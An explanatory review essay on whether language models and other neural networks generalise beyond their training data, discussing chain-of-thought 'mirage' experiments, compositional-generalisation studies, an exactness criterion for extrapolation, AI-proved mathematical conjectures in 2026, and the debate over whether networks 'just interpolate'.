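Language models can split a problem into steps by writing them out, a method called chain of thought. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this lets a model handle new kinds of problem. They trained transformers from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One shifts every letter 13 places through the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end of the string. A problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer.

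The models were right every time on combinations of operations from the training data. When the test used a new combination of familiar operations, only 0.01% of responses were entirely correct, and when it used an unfamiliar operation, none were. Models trained on every combination except moving the first letter twice produced correct written steps but almost always gave the wrong final answer.

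The opposite mismatch appeared when a model had learned the two operations in one order and had to apply them in the other. The model evidently repeated the order it had learned, so its intermediate strings were wrong. Its answers were still right because both orders give the same result (APPLE becomes CCYRN, for example).

Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, and sometimes added or removed letters to make four. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. The models quickly learned to handle the new kind of problem when it made up only about 0.015% of the training data.

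In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects to this conclusion. He argues that applying fixed operations to letters is computation and not reasoning, since the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon a bad one. He adds that we can learn little about large models from one with about 600,000 weights, and that the study does not compare models with people, who also do worse outside their field. A later version of the study weakens the objection about size. It includes models of up to 3 billion weights trained from scratch, and fine-tuned models of 8 and 14 billion weights, which showed similar trends.

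The training data may be a bigger limitation than model size. Two operations form only four ordered pairs, and training on three of them does little to make a model learn a general rule for combining operations.

The study's theoretical argument does not establish the conclusion either. It proves that the expected loss on test problems is at most the training loss plus 2B times the distance between the training and test distributions, plus a sampling term, where B is the largest possible loss. Distributions over four-letter and five-letter strings have no strings in common, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum. The bound is then at least 2B, which is higher than any possible loss, so it is consistent with both complete success and complete failure.

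### Longer chains from familiar steps

Later work used more varied training problems and got much better results. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on chains of five operations such as reversing a string or removing duplicates. The table shows its accuracy on new chains, with and without written steps.

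| Length of training chains | Steps written out | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 92% | 63% | 36% | 22% |
| 1 | No | 11% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| 3 | Yes | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| 3 | No | 76% | 30% | 11% | 5% |
| 3 and 5 | Yes | 100% | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| 3 and 5 | No | 51% | 27% | 12% | 6% |

Writing out the steps accounted for most of the difference in accuracy, but training on chains also mattered. If every step had the same independent chance of success, the 92% accuracy on three-step chains of the model trained on single steps would correspond to 97% per step, but its accuracy on nine-step chains would correspond to only 85% per step. Longer chains therefore gave the model more chances to make an error and also made each step harder.

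The model could also combine operations it had never seen combined. When the researchers left reversal out of all the training chains and taught it only as a single step, accuracy on nine-step chains was still 87%. When they left out duplication instead, accuracy was 67%. Average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68% when the written steps did not restate the current string and the remaining operations.

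Their theory explains why this generalisation is possible. If the written state contains all the information needed for the next step, the expected loss on the whole problem is at most a constant times the sum of the expected losses on the steps. The constant depends on the length of each written step, not the number of steps. A long chain that appears nowhere in the training data can therefore have a small error if its steps are familiar and accurate.

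Training a model on single steps is often not enough for it to carry out a sequence of them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used reinforcement learning to train models either on single changes to a data structure, such as one insertion, or on sequences of changes. Training on sequences also improved performance on single changes, but training on single changes carried over poorly to sequences. The gap was largest on a task that required calculating several branches separately and then merging them. Models trained on the single steps did those steps almost perfectly, but their scores on the full task soon fell to nearly zero.

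A model can also produce its own longer training problems. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, started with a small transformer that could add numbers of three to seven digits. They joined short sums it had solved into longer ones, so 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 became 1133 + 2244 = 3377. Training the model on these longer sums and repeating the process extended its range to 23 digits. Joining fails if the right-hand sum carries a digit, so the researchers filtered out those cases. The model still learned to carry across the join, probably because it had learned carrying elsewhere in the number.

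The same method had a clear limit on another task, in which the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. When two strings were joined to make a training example, the label never gave a run longer than the longest in either part. Accuracy was close to zero when a run crossed the join and was three symbols longer than the longest run in either part. Training on longer strings had not taught the model to report runs longer than those in its labels.

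Some networks repeat a learned step internally, without writing it down. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. One of their networks followed chains of relations between entities, such as from a person to a parent to a birthplace. After training on inputs of up to 12 tokens, it tracked every intermediate entity correctly on inputs of 15 tokens. On inputs of 30 tokens, its accuracy on hops 12 to 19 was 5.5%. Copying in its internal state from a run on 20 tokens raised this to 84%, so the network could still apply the step, but its own state had degraded.

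They also found that correct answers on longer problems do not prove that a network follows the intended steps. In one task, the network repeatedly multiplies a running number and adds 1, modulo 50. If the next multiplier is 10, the result depends only on the running number modulo 5, so the network does not need to keep the full number. Some networks gave correct final answers even though many of the intended intermediate values were barely detectable inside them.

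### Exactness at inference

Rocha and colleagues argue that a model's answers hold outside its training data only if its representation of an input is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. An approximation fitted to one region does not meet this criterion, however small its error there, because the model must compute the rule itself.

The criterion applies to how a model produces answers, not how it was trained, so gradient descent can be used to find an exact rule. The rule need not be a logical one. A program that calculates exact probabilities from given factors qualifies, even though its outputs vary continuously. In a system with several parts, each output is subject to the limits of the fitted parts used to compute it.

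One argument for the criterion is that small errors can grow when a model applies one step after another. If each step adds an error of 10⁻⁴ and doubles the error it receives, the total after 20 steps is 10⁻⁴ × (2²⁰ − 1), or about 105. If every step is exact, the total error stays at zero.

The main example uses the target sin(x² + y²), which depends only on the distance r from the origin. The training data are 1,200 points with r between 1 and 2.2, and the queries have r between 2.2 and 4. In terms of u = r², the training data cover 1 to 4.84 and the queries cover 4.84 to 16. The sine repeats every 2π, so the target has the same value at r = 3, where u = 9, as at u = 9 − 2π ≈ 2.72, which is within the training range.

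Two bands of queries fold back into the training range in this way, from u = 7.28 to 11.12 and from 13.57 to 16. They make up 6.27 of the 11.16 units that the queries cover, or 56.2%, and 56.3% of the sampled queries fell in them. A search over short formulas recovered the sine exactly, with an error of about 10⁻¹⁶ on these queries. A group of six neural networks had an average error of 4.43 on them, although the target always lies between −1 and 1.

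Methods that measure uncertainty ranked the queries in the wrong order. The queries whose answers followed from the data and the repeating pattern were on average 1.16 from the nearest training example, compared with 0.82 for the others, and the networks disagreed more about them. A detector based on distance would therefore have tended to flag the wrong queries. For example, the query at r = 2.5 is much closer to the data than the one at r = 3, but it does not fold back into the training range.

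These answers depended on an assumption as well as the data. The training range covers 61% of one period, so the examples alone cannot show that the function repeats. The search found a repeating formula because it could use the sine and preferred short formulas. Without the sine among its available operations, it returned a wrong formula, although the much larger error on the training data could have revealed the problem. A query's distance from the training data therefore measures how much the answer depends on assumptions beyond the data, but not whether those assumptions are right.

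### Testing the criterion

The criterion correctly separates many of the earlier cases. ReLU networks extrapolate straight lines but not parabolas, even with more training data inside the range. The criterion also explains why Wei's network, which computes each step exactly, keeps working at lengths where the others fail.

But Wei's network also does not fit the criterion neatly. It uses a fitted network at every step and rounds the result. Rocha and colleagues say that putting a threshold on a fitted network's output does not make it exact, because the threshold is itself a fitted boundary. Yet rounding removes any error smaller than a half, and with rounding, each step matched the true rule closely enough for the network to multiply 4,096-bit numbers. Similarly, the network for modular addition uses approximate cosines, but its answer is exactly right whenever the errors are smaller than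 the gap between the best score and the next.

These networks do seem to compute the rule exactly once their outputs are rounded or compared. Finding a fitted part in a system therefore does not show that the system is inexact. That depends on whether its remaining errors can ever change an answer. These networks don't meet the conditions that Rocha and colleagues set for refuting their position, because those conditions require a fully differentiable system and rounding is not differentiable.

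The criterion is stricter than most uses of "generalise". Networks have made useful predictions for unfamiliar materials and larger proteins without computing any exact law. Rocha and colleagues would call these approximations that happened to hold. Their criterion is therefore best read as a condition for being exactly right at any distance from the training examples. They say they have argued for it but not proved it.

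### New mathematics as evidence

In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems, which is harder to explain by similarity to known answers. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the model Fable, followed in July. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that the proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

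These results rule out interpolation in the plain sense of answering a question by copying or averaging the answers to similar questions. No text contained the answers, and the typical answer to a question about any of these conjectures was that it remained open, so a nearest-neighbour rule over known results could only have repeated that.

They do not show that every step was new. A proof is a long sequence of moves, and each move can be familiar even if the sequence is not. With 20 familiar moves to choose from at each of 50 steps, there are about 10^65 sequences, so almost none can appear in any training set. Combining known methods can therefore lead far from any known proof, just as Wei's network handles long numbers using familiar local patterns. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.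 Her assessment makes simple recombination less likely in that proof, although a new construction can still be built with known techniques.

Search and checking can also explain part of the success. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and a reliable checker rejects the rest, 300 independent attempts will find a solution 95% of the time. Mathematics suits this approach because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), notes that this counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Something must therefore have guided the search well, most likely what the model had learned.

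Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on the day of the Unique Games proof, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven, with little human steering.

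*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) suggests counting reasoning as in-distribution only if both the answer and the path to it lie close to the training data. The new proofs don't qualify, because their answers lie far from the data. Whether their paths do too depends on how we measure the distance between arguments, and there is no agreed measure for arguments in ordinary language.

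### The dispute over "just interpolation"

Domingos's claim that gradient descent produces kernel machines is the most formal version of the view that networks only compare queries with examples. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that any learning algorithm becomes a kernel method if the kernel may depend on the data. For a trained model f, one such kernel is K(x, x′) = f(x)f(x′). A kernel machine that uses this kernel and a single example x₁ with a non-zero output, weighted by 1/f(x₁), returns f(x) for every x. The same construction works for a pocket calculator, so being a kernel machine in this sense does not limit what a model can compute.

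The path kernel contains more information than this, because it records how each example changed the model during training. Domingos could also fairly describe the angles in modular addition as features that gradient descent selected from those the architecture allowed. But selecting them gave the network a rule for pairs whose closest examples would all give the wrong answer, and a reader would not expect that from "memorising and comparing". Domingos has since proposed Tensor Logic, a programming language that combines neural and logical computation. Rocha and colleagues explain that its reasoning becomes purely deductive at one setting, so he does not think learned representations and exact rules are incompatible.

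François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how well systems adapt to new tasks, argues instead in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* that deep networks generalise by interpolating on a smooth surface fitted to the data. This works for queries close to the training data, but he thinks genuinely new problems also require reasoning with discrete programs. Rocha and colleagues cite a comparison on ARC-AGI by Wen-Ding Li and colleagues, who trained the same architecture either to write a program or to predict the answer directly. Writing programs worked better for precise calculations and combining concepts, while direct prediction worked better for fuzzier visual concepts.

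The mathematical results fit part of Chollet's view, since they involve long written reasoning and answers that a program or person can check. They fit less well with a sharp division between interpolation and program search, because the deep network proposes the steps, and without good proposals the search would have too many possibilities to try.

Others find the question itself unhelpful. Balestriero and colleagues' convex-hull argument implies that nearly every prediction in high dimensions is extrapolation, whether it is easy or hard. Goedecke similarly objects to asking whether models "really" reason, which he considers a philosophical question that first needs a definition of real reasoning. In modular addition, the same prediction can be interpolation or extrapolation depending on the representation. The pair (3, 5) lies outside the convex hull of all the other pairs in the encoding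 that the network receives, so answering it is extrapolation there. But the idealised algorithm computes angles in which (3, 5) falls on exactly the same point as (2, 6), which makes answering it interpolation.
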